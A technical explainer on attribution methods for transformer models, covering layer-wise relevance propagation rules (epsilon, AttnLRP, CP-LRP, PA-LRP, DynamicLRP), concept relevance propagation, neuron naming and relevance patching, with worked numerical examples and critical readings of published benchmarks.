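The two scores add up to 4, and the missing 1 belongs to the bias. No token produced the bias, so its relevance doesn't reach the input. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron, so they count this relevance as absorbed, not lost. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if every bias in the model is set to zero. They suggest doing this to check the code.

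The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without it, if two contributions of 10 and −9.9 give an output of 0.1, a relevance of 1 is split into scores of 100 and −99. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the scores shrink to 50 and −49.5, which add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. In practice $\varepsilon$ is far smaller and the loss is negligible, but the rule does not strictly conserve relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) notes that the fraction of relevance the rule passes on also varies between outputs.

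For operations that are not sums, Achtibat and colleagues approximate the operation with a linear function around a chosen reference point:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji} x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

$J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde{b}_j$ is everything the linear terms leave out, including the approximation error. Each input gets relevance in proportion to its linear term. If the reference point is the actual input, the rule amounts to gradient times input for that one operation. The rules below differ in their reference point and in how they handle $\tilde{b}_j$'s share of the relevance.

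In a network made only of linear layers without biases, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input and leave-one-out with a baseline of zero, regardless of these choices.

### Activation functions and normalisation

An activation function, such as the one in each feed-forward neuron, takes one number and returns one number, so its single input gets all of the output's relevance. Achtibat and colleagues call this the identity rule.

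This solves the problem that gradient times input has with flat functions. In the example where two words carry the same evidence and the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the flat step now passes all its relevance back to the sum. The epsilon rule then divides that relevance equally between the words, so each gets 0.5. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same result but need more runs of the model.

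The residual stream needs no special rule, because adding a layer's output to the stream is a linear operation with weights of 1. When a layer adds −1 to a stream value of 3 and the sum has a relevance of 2, the epsilon rule assigns a relevance of 3 to the original stream value and −1 to the layer's output.

Normalisation is harder. Transformers rescale the stream before or after each block to keep its values at a standard size. One common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared component, so it turns both $(3, -3)$ and $(6, -6)$ into $(1, -1)$. Because scaling the whole input up or down does not change the output, the gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. For the first component of the output, which is 1, the two inputs have scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

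Ali and colleagues worked out how much relevance survives gradient times input in LayerNorm, a version that also subtracts the mean:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant inside LayerNorm itself, typically $10^{-6}$. With a variance of 1, about one millionth of the total gets through.

Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a fixed number while computing the explanation. In the RMSNorm example the divisor is 3, so the first output is $x_1 / 3$, and the inputs get relevances of 1 and 0. AttnLRP uses the same rule, which Achtibat and colleagues derive by taking zero as the reference point. Their derivation gives some theoretical support to what Ali and colleagues had proposed as a practical fix. The rule ignores how a large component shrinks all the others by raising the divisor, but accounting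 for that effect loses almost all the relevance.

### One attention step

An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get the attention logits, then multiplies the attention weights by the values. The epsilon rule works for a product only if one factor is fixed. If we apply it once with the weights fixed and once with the values fixed, each factor gets all of the relevance, so the total doubles.

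CP-LRP avoids this by treating the attention weights as constants. For a head's output $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$ with relevance $R$, it assigns

$$R(v_i) = \frac{a_i v_i}{o} R, \qquad R(a_i) = 0$$

AttnLRP splits the relevance of each term equally between its two factors:

$$R(v_i) = R(a_i) = \frac{a_i v_i}{2\,o} R$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so with a baseline of zero both factors get the same credit. This is why 2 and 3 each got a Shapley value of 3 when their product was 6.

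Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are the single numbers 4 and −4. The output is then $3 - 1 = 2$. Let the relevance of the output also be 2.

| | First value | Second value | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both rows add up to 2. CP-LRP's scores are also the effects of setting each value to zero while holding the attention weights fixed. Neither row gives the effect of removing a token altogether. Without the first token, all the attention would go to the second and the output would be −4, a drop of 6. Without the second token, the output would rise from 2 to 4. These effects of 6 and −2 include the change in the attention weights, which CP-LRP leaves out and AttnLRP only approximates.

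Ali and colleagues held the attention weights fixed because ordinary gradients break conservation here. In this example, the output is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to the values and about 1.65 each to the queries and keys, for a total of about 5.3. They show that the excess is twice the covariance between the logits and the values, so some heads get too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

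CP-LRP restores conservation but cannot score anything that affects the output only by changing the attention weights. Suppose a prompt reads "Anna is 30. Ben is 40. Ben's age is". The last "Ben" determines which number the model should copy. If that is its only role, it acts through queries and keys, and CP-LRP gives all the relevance to "40" and none to that "Ben". To give that "Ben" any relevance, AttnLRP has to pass relevance back through the softmax.

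### The softmax rule and its bias

AttnLRP's rule for the softmax takes the actual logits as the reference point. For a logit $z_i$ with attention weight $a_i$,

$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k) \Big)$$

In the example, logits of $\ln 3$ and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25. The weights have relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which add to 1. The first logit gets $\ln 3 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1) = 0.824$, and the second gets $0 \times (-0.5 - 0.25 \times 1) = 0$. The logits therefore receive 0.824 of the weights' total relevance of 1, and the bias term absorbs the other 0.176. The 0.824 then divides equally between the query and the first token's key.

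Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by pointing out that a softmax returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens even when all its logits are zero. Part of every weight is therefore present by default, like the bias of a linear layer, and should not be attributed to the logits.

Earlier versions of LRP conserved relevance through the softmax, either by passing each weight's relevance straight to its logit or by spreading the bias term over the logits. Both approaches can give relevance to a logit of zero, which makes the next backward step numerically unstable because it divides by that logit. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both on a question about Mount Everest with LLaMA 2-7b, scores reached a magnitude of $10^{15}$, while those from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gives up exact conservation at this step, a worthwhile tradeoff for the added stability.

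A more serious weakness appears when we add 1 to both logits. As with next-token logits, this leaves the result of the softmax unchanged, but the relevances shift:

| Logits | First logit's relevance | Second logit's relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln 3$ and 0 | 0.824 | 0 | 0.824 |
| $\ln 3 + 1$ and 1 | 1.574 | −0.75 | 0.824 |

The total does not change, but its division between the tokens depends on the level of the logits, which is arbitrary and doesn't affect the model's output. In the first row, the second logit gets no relevance only because it happens to be zero. The output is equally sensitive to both logits, since a slight increase in the first raises it at a rate of 1.5 per unit and a slight increase in the second lowers it at the same rate. The scores AttnLRP assigns to individual queries and keys therefore warrant more caution than those it assigns to values. The rule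 for products has a related flaw. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rule can give equivalent networks different relevance.

The rule also fails when attention is concentrated on one token. As the first weight approaches 1, the output approaches 4. If the output has a relevance of 4, AttnLRP assigns 2 to the first value and 2 to the first weight. The softmax function is nearly flat at this point, so it passes back $z_1 (2 - 1 \times 2) = 0$, and the bias absorbs half the relevance. CP-LRP would assign all 4 to the first value. Evenly spread attention can also cause errors. You et al. note that when the logits are large but similar, a linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token.

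The model's final softmax, which turns logits into next-token probabilities, has the same problem as the softmax in attention, but there is no value path to carry the other half of the relevance. When a token's probability is close to 1, almost no relevance gets through. Achtibat and colleagues therefore always started from a logit. To explain a probability, they suggest first flattening the distribution by dividing the logits by a number above 1, but they had not studied how well this works. Predictive entropy is computed from probabilities, so explaining it with LRP also requires handling this softmax.

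### Running the rules in one backward pass

Standard software for computing gradients can apply most of the rules. Ali and colleagues mark the attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, so that no gradient flows through them, and then compute gradient times input as usual. This implements CP-LRP's treatment of attention and normalisation, and takes no longer than computing an unmodified gradient.

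Arras and colleagues extended this approach to AttnLRP. They halve each factor's gradient in a product. At an activation function, they replace the derivative with the ratio of output to input, so that multiplying by the input gives back the whole relevance. The softmax gradient needs no change, because AttnLRP's rule for that layer is already gradient times input.

Later papers apply the method beyond text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a one-pass version on models that forecast time series, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to language models that also take images. Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP's relevance for neurons to find neurons that changed a prediction when switched off or amplified.

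### The 2024 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on models that are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the rules.

For LLaMA 2-7b, the researchers used two deletion curves per text. Both tracked the target logit as the researchers replaced token embeddings with zeros, the first from the most relevant token to the least and the second in the opposite order. The first curve should drop early and the second should stay high, so a larger area between them is better. They ran this test on 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. For IMDB film reviews, the model classified each review as positive or negative, using a final layer that the researchers had trained for the purpose. For Wikipedia articles, it predicted the next word after 512 tokens.

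They also asked two other models questions from SQuAD v2. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly and counted how often the token with the highest score lay inside the answer in the passage. The last two columns of the table show this top-1 accuracy.

| Method | IMDB, area | Wikipedia, area | SQuAD v2, Mixtral 8x7b | SQuAD v2, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
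| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best result in every column, tying with gradient-weighted rollout on Flan-T5-XL. The standard errors were about 0.05 for IMDB and 0.13 for Wikipedia, so chance does not explain its lead there. LRP is in effect gradient times input with a modified gradient, and the near-zero areas for ordinary gradient times input show how much those modifications matter.

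Two of the comparisons are less convincing than they look. The researchers ran integrated gradients with only 20 points on the path from the baseline, which is the low end of the usual range, and deep models can need many more. The SQuAD figures measure plausibility, because they rest on the assumption that the model should rely mainly on the answer's own words. They also depend on the measure. When the researchers compared all positively scored tokens with the answer, the overlap for Mixtral was 0.72 with AttnLRP and 0.83 with AtMan.

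It would be natural to credit the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP to the attention rules, but Achtibat and colleagues also replaced CP-LRP's rules one type of layer at a time, and those results show otherwise:

| Rules in use | IMDB, LLaMA 2-7b | Wikipedia, LLaMA 2-7b | SQuAD v2, Mixtral 8x7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
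| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in routing layers | – | – | 0.96 |

LLaMA 2's feed-forward blocks multiply two versions of their input, one of which gates the other. AttnLRP splits the relevance of this product equally between the two. Mixtral also has routing layers, which use a softmax to decide how much each of several feed-forward blocks contributes. In all three columns, roughly half the gain came from outside the attention heads.

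Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues had to decide how CP-LRP would handle them. They treated the gate as a constant, as CP-LRP does with the attention weights. This extension is reasonable, but it means that much of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP is relative to a choice made by AttnLRP's own developers.

The two methods often agree on models with few such layers. As the researchers describe it, Flan-T5-XL has no gates or routing, and its accuracies were 0.94 and 0.91. On ViT-B-16, an image classifier, the areas were 6.19 for AttnLRP and 6.06 for CP-LRP. Both figures depend on replacing the epsilon rule in most linear layers with a variant that favors positive contributions. With the epsilon rule throughout, they dropped to 2.79 and 2.53, so the rule for linear layers mattered far more for this model than the rule for attention. *Attribution-based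 diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of how cells respond to interventions. Switching from AttnLRP's attention rule to CP-LRP's barely changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells.

### Cost compared with removing tokens

LRP takes the same number of passes through the model however many units we score. The version that saves memory by recomputing some activations takes two forward passes and one backward pass. By comparison, removing tokens one at a time from a 4,096-token prompt takes about 4,096 forward passes. To score internal neurons by removal, we would have to repeat the process in every layer, while LRP scores them in the same backward pass as the tokens.

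Removal uses less memory than LRP because a forward pass can discard activations, while LRP needs them again for its backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues measured both approaches on a machine with four 40 GB processors. Removal could handle LLaMA 2-70b with its full context of 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP ran out of memory on longer prompts because it needed more than the 160 GB available.

LRP's speed advantage also shrinks when the pieces of text being scored are large, such as sentences. Leave-one-out needs only 21 runs for an article of 20 sentences, and it works on models whose internals are not available. LRP makes the most sense for scoring tokens in long prompts or units inside a model.

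### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself treats a text as an unordered set of tokens, so transformers need a way to encode position. The older approach adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama, Qwen and many other models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP lose relevance because they score tokens but not positions.

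When the positional encoding is a vector added to the embedding, a method that reports only the token's share of the relevance omits the position's share. For example, if one component of the embedding is 3 and the position adds 1, the first layer receives 4. If that 4 has a relevance of 2, the epsilon rule gives 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to its position, and the method drops the 0.5. In DeiT, a family of image classifiers, positions held 9% to 22% of the total relevance, depending on model size.

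Rotary encoding requires another product rule, because the model multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix. In their method, PA-LRP, Bakish and colleagues apply AttnLRP's equal split, so the matrix gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. They record the matrix's relevance separately for each layer. A token's final score is the positive relevance of its embedding plus the positive relevance of its position in every layer.

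In an invented two-token model, AttnLRP assigns zero relevance to both tokens because all the relevance ends up in biases and constants. The model's queries and keys ignore the tokens' content, its values are constant, and it uses ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts attention logits according to distance. Its output therefore depends only on position.

In tests on language models, Bakish and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in order of relevance and recorded how performance changed. The figures below are areas under the resulting curve for one of the test's two versions, and higher is better.

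| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The improvements are consistent but small. They are larger on a second measure, based on squared error. On film reviews, the error dropped by 14.5% for LLaMA-2 7B. For the much smaller Tiny-LLaMA, PA-LRP reduced the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915. Bakish and colleagues state a reduction of 51%, but that figure belongs to the version that uses only positions.

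Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that it carries a strong signal of its own. This result doesn't show that the model relied on word order. With rotary encoding, a position gets its relevance from the query and key of the token that occupies it, and the equal split makes the positional and content shares the same size. A high positional score may therefore only mean that the token's content attracted attention.

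How PA-LRP adds up its scores also seems to matter more than the positions do. It keeps only the positive relevance from each layer, which prevents later layers from cancelling earlier ones. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step for LLaMA-2 7B, the area for film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. But discarding negative relevance means the final scores no longer add up to the target, even though PA-LRP tracks positions mainly to restore this conservation.

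### Rules for operations instead of layers

The usual software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of each model it supports, with a rule attached to every type of layer, and a new architecture may not have such a copy. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software such as PyTorch already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward without changing the model.

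The main obstacle is that the graph stores only what gradients require. If $c = a + b$, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 whatever their values are, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$. LRP needs both values to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and searches further back through the graph until it finds stored values it can use to recompute $a$ and $b$. It then applies the delayed rule and carries the result forward along the path it has already searched.

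Residual connections can leave two such searches waiting for each other, because one path skips a block that the other goes through. DynamicLRP then lets the searches run ahead of the normal order. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the total running time still grows at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

The rule they give for addition divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|} R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|} R_c$$

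Suppose 3 and −1 add up to 2, and this sum has a relevance of 2. The new rule divides the relevance in proportion to the numbers' absolute values, so it assigns them 1.5 and 0.5, while the epsilon rule assigns 3 and −1. The new rule conserves relevance and avoids extreme values when two large numbers nearly cancel, but it gives positive relevance to the number that lowered the sum. A transformer adds to its residual stream twice in every layer, so the choice of rule could change which components seem to support an answer.

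DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 models. The models included Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, the speech recogniser Whisper, and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. The remaining 25 nodes involved two operations that would be easy to add.

Having a rule for each operation does not guarantee that the resulting scores are faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested the scores on four of the models, none larger than 780 million parameters. On SQuAD v2, the highest-scoring token lay inside the reference answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. It lay inside the model's own answer for 97.5% and 98.6%, respectively. The second pair of percentages is more relevant to what the model did, but the study ran no other attribution method on these questions, so there is no direct comparison.

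The tests on image classifiers do include comparisons. On ViT-B-16, the area between deletion curves was 1.46 for both DynamicLRP and AttnLRP's own software. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used 1.6 GB of memory against 0.96 GB. On VGG16, an older network without attention, DynamicLRP's area was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. DynamicLRP was slower than Zennit and used more memory.

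The tie on ViT-B-16 is good evidence that DynamicLRP can reproduce a specialised implementation. It is weaker evidence about AttnLRP's softmax rule, because Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in that test and sent relevance only through the last product in each attention block, much as CP-LRP does. They did use AttnLRP's rules for Flan-T5-large. For Mamba, Whisper and the recent Llama and Qwen models, they measured only coverage.

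## Relevance of neurons, features and concepts

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every neuron as it works back from the output to the input, but it doesn't show what each neuron represents. Concept-relevance methods need both a score and a label for each internal unit, and either can be wrong. A method may give a high score to a unit that the output didn't depend on, or a researcher may label a neuron "cold weather" when it responds to something else.

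### Restricting relevance to chosen units

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) adds one operation to LRP, which is to block the relevance of some units and let the rest through. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers. The layers of these networks apply many small pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in the image. The researchers treat each channel as one concept and proceed in four steps:

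1. Choose a target, such as the output for "dog", and run LRP backward to a layer of interest.
2. Rank the layer's units by relevance and choose one or more of them.
3. Set the relevance of every other unit in that layer to zero.
4. Continue LRP to the input, which gives a map of the parts that contributed through the chosen units.

In symbols, the relevance that unit $j$ in layer $l$ passes to unit $i$ in the layer below is

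$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

The fraction is the ordinary LRP rule, where $z_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s contribution to unit $j$ and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$. The set $\theta_l$ lists the units chosen in layer $l$, and $\theta$ holds the choices already made in higher layers. The symbol $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is the chosen unit $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum keeps the relevance of chosen units unchanged and sets that of all other units to zero. If we choose no units in a layer, all relevance passes through it. If we choose "dog" at the output and a fur channel in a middle layer, only relevance that passes through both reaches the image.

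In an invented example, a model reads "The judge left the court", and one of its layers has just two neurons, one for law and one for sport. The law neuron has a relevance of 2 and the sport neuron −1, which add up to the target of 1. The law neuron receives an input of 3 from "judge" and 1 from "court", while the sport neuron receives input only from "court".

| | "judge" | "court" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
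| Through the law neuron | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Through the sport neuron | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Ordinary LRP gives "court" a score of −0.5, as if the word only counted against the output. The two conditional maps show that it supports the output through one neuron and opposes it through the other. They add up to the ordinary map because LRP redistributes each neuron's relevance independently of the others. The scores in each map add up to the relevance of its neuron, except for what biases absorb in lower layers.

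### Finding out what a unit stands for

The usual way to interpret a unit is activation maximisation, which collects the inputs that activate it most. Achtibat, Dreyer and their co-authors proposed relevance maximisation instead. It collects the inputs $x$ with the highest value of

$$T(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta)$$

where $i$ runs over the positions at which the network applies the channel. A variant adds up the relevance over all positions.

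The two methods can select different inputs because a unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a coefficient, which summarises how the later layers use the unit for the chosen target. A unit with an activation of 10 and a coefficient of 0.1 has a relevance of 1. On another input, the same unit may have an activation of 2 and a coefficient of 2, which gives a relevance of 4. The coefficient can also be zero or negative, so a unit can respond strongly to an image but contribute nothing to the answer, or count against it.

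Channels with similar activations can differ in their relevance to a class. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in an image classifier that all responded to buttons, with activations similar enough to suggest that they were redundant. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For the class "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered for typewriter keyboards.

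Relevance maximisation can also change the name given to a channel. Several channels in another layer of the same classifier appeared to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The images in which these channels were most relevant contained written characters, many of which were watermarks. The network had learned to use watermarks as evidence for "safe", "whistle", "mop" and other classes whose training photographs often carried them.

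In all these cases a person chose the name by looking at the example images, a judgement the researchers describe as subjective. They then tested the concept's importance by setting channels to zero. Doing this to the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark reduced the classifier's confidence in "safe" for one photograph, but the network could still recognise the safe from other features. The test confirmed that the channels had an effect, but couldn't show whether "watermark" was the right name for them.

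A user study gives some evidence that the names and maps help. The researchers trained two image classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture, and asked people to decide from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Each group of 25 participants saw explanations from one method. With CRP and relevance maximisation, participants correctly identified 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it didn't. With integrated gradients the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing, yet that group was the most confident. The CRP group found its explanations the least clear. All participants knew about the border in advance, so the study tested whether explanations help people confirm a suspicion, which is easier than discovering an unexpected concept.

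### From image channels to neurons in a language model

In a transformer, the closest equivalent of a convolutional channel is a neuron in a feed-forward block, because the model applies the same neuron at every token position. If we have LRP rules for attention, we can add up the neuron's relevance over all positions, block the relevance of the other neurons, and propagate what remains back to the prompt. We can also use relevance maximisation by searching a collection of texts instead of images.

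Neurons in a language model can also be named using the model's vocabulary, a source of names that an image classifier lacks. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. These tokens suggest how the neuron affects the output, whereas the texts that activate it suggest what it responds to. The scores leave out indirect effects, so they are less informative for neurons in early layers.

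In their 2024 AttnLRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues tried this approach on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model. The model continued the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and they used AttnLRP to rank the neurons that contributed. Apart from the first three layers, the most relevant neurons were mostly in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

To name the neuron, the researchers collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated it most. These mentioned January temperatures, near-freezing water and cold winters. They then applied AttnLRP, starting from the neuron's activation instead of the output, to highlight the words in each sentence that had activated it. For one neuron at one position, the resulting map is proportional to a CRP map, since both divide a single number among the same inputs. The neuron's output vector promoted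 "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing", as well as "Rudolph". Both the sentences and the promoted words therefore suggest a name such as "cold". However, because the researchers selected the sentences by activation, this evidence doesn't show in which contexts the neuron is most relevant.

For the prompt "Children love to eat sugar and", which led to "sweets", the most relevant neuron was number 5687 in layer 18, whose output vector promoted words about candy and temptation. The researchers then switched off the "cold" neuron, strongly amplified this "candy" neuron, and prompted the model with "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, number 4104 in layer 17, which they associated with dryness, thirst and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

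These results support the names better than the relevance scores. A neuron that promotes words about candy should produce such words when amplified strongly enough, even if it had no part in the original answer. The candy experiment also changed two neurons together, so it can't isolate the effect of switching off the "cold" neuron. A direct test would switch off that neuron alone on many prompts about cold places and compare the effect with that of switching off other neurons. The published examples cover only a few prompts and have no such control, so they are best read as illustrations.

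### Neurons for a language

A larger test uses groups of neurons and a concept whose name is not in doubt, the language of the text. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, looked for neurons specific to English, Chinese and Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. They ran texts in each language through the model and used LRP to compute each neuron's relevance for each text. They then ranked neurons by kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution is dominated by rare, extreme values:

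$$\text{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R_n - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $R_n$ is the relevance of neuron $n$ across the texts in one language, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A neuron with high kurtosis in Vietnamese and low kurtosis elsewhere is a candidate for the Vietnamese set.

Kurtosis is an odd choice for finding the neurons that a language needs. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, even though it matters far more often. Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidates, which they then test by setting each group of neurons to zero and running multiple-choice tests in the three languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

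| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random set, matched to the Chinese one | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

The English and Vietnamese sets clearly contain important neurons. Sets chosen by LAPE, an older method based on activation, never moved a score by more than 1.2 points. This is good evidence that relevance finds neurons with larger effects than activation does.

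The evidence that the neurons belong to one language is much weaker. Le and Li summarise selectivity with a score that rises when performance drops more in the target language than in the others. The Vietnamese set scored 0.475, against 0.060 for a random set, but the Chinese set scored 0.078, against 0.153 for random. The Chinese result contradicts their statement that CRANE did better in every setting. Removing the "Chinese" neurons lowered performance by 1.6 points in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese.

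Allowing for guessing also changes the English result. All three tests offer four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Removing the English set eliminated 53% of the model's advantage over guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. These neurons seem to support the model's performance in general. Written answers from the chat version of the model also support this interpretation. Without the English set, their average grade from GPT-4o, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell by 2.0 in English and by 3.8 in Vietnamese.

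Only the Vietnamese set fits its name well. Removing it lowered the chat model's grade by 2.1 in Vietnamese, 1.3 in Chinese and less than 0.1 in English. The names in this study came from the language of the texts, and the intervention showed that two of the three didn't fit. Most methods for naming neurons don't allow such a check.

### Comparing two prompts

Setting a neuron to zero can put the model in a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Activation patching avoids part of this problem by giving the neuron the value it has on a second prompt. The difference between the prompts also determines what the score measures. If the prompts differ only in which of two people hands over a book, and replacing a neuron's value changes the answer, that neuron must carry information related to this difference.

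Patching needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the target. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept this product but replaced the gradient with the coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big( n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}}) \big)^{\top} \rho_n$$

Here $n(x)$ is the unit's activation on prompt $x$, and $\rho_n$ is the number or vector by which LRP multiplies the activation to get the relevance. This method, relevance patching, averages the product over many pairs of prompts. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair.

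Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the original prompt and 4 on the second, with a coefficient of 0.6. Its ordinary relevance, which is measured against an activation of zero, is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$. Its relevance patching score is $(4 - 5) \times 0.6 = -0.6$, the estimated change in the target if the neuron took its value from the second prompt. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts has a patching score of zero, however large its ordinary relevance, because it can't explain the difference between them.

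Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences. In each sentence, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to fill in the recipient's name at the end. The second sentence in each pair swaps the two people's roles. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for the gradient version and 0.956 for relevance patching. This is a striking case, but relevance patching also did better across the other seven models, especially for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Like CP-LRP, relevance patching misses effects that run only through attention weights.

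The second test used sparse autoencoder features involved in subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Relevance patching was about as faithful as integrated gradients and required less computation. In both tests, the researchers chose the concept by designing the pairs, then used actual interventions to check whether the selected units mattered. Neither step shows what an individual unit represents. For example, a neuron that distinguishes giver from recipient might track grammatical role, order of mention or repetition of a name, and only further pairs could show which.

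### When one neuron carries several concepts

The main objection to naming neurons is that one neuron may take part in several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. The watermark channel, for example, also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, so deleting it to stop the model relying on the watermark would damage classes for which the channel is legitimately useful. Relevance maximisation helps a little because it can collect separate examples of the channel for each output, but the channel is still a single unit.

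Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent the important neurons are across examples of the same task. They applied relevance patching to five models with at most 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of neurons, then identified those that recurred in at least half the examples. In the median case, recurring neurons made up 4.5% of an example's set. For attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the figure was 78.4%.

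The few recurring neurons were still important. Setting them to zero damaged their own task far more than doing the same to another task's neurons, which wasn't true of the heads and blocks. The 4.5% also amounts to roughly 1,000 to 1,600 neurons, because these models have between 229,376 and 350,208. But a neuron that ranks highly on one prompt often doesn't on the next prompt of the same kind, so the "cold" neuron in Phi-1.5 needs testing on more than one sentence about ice bears.

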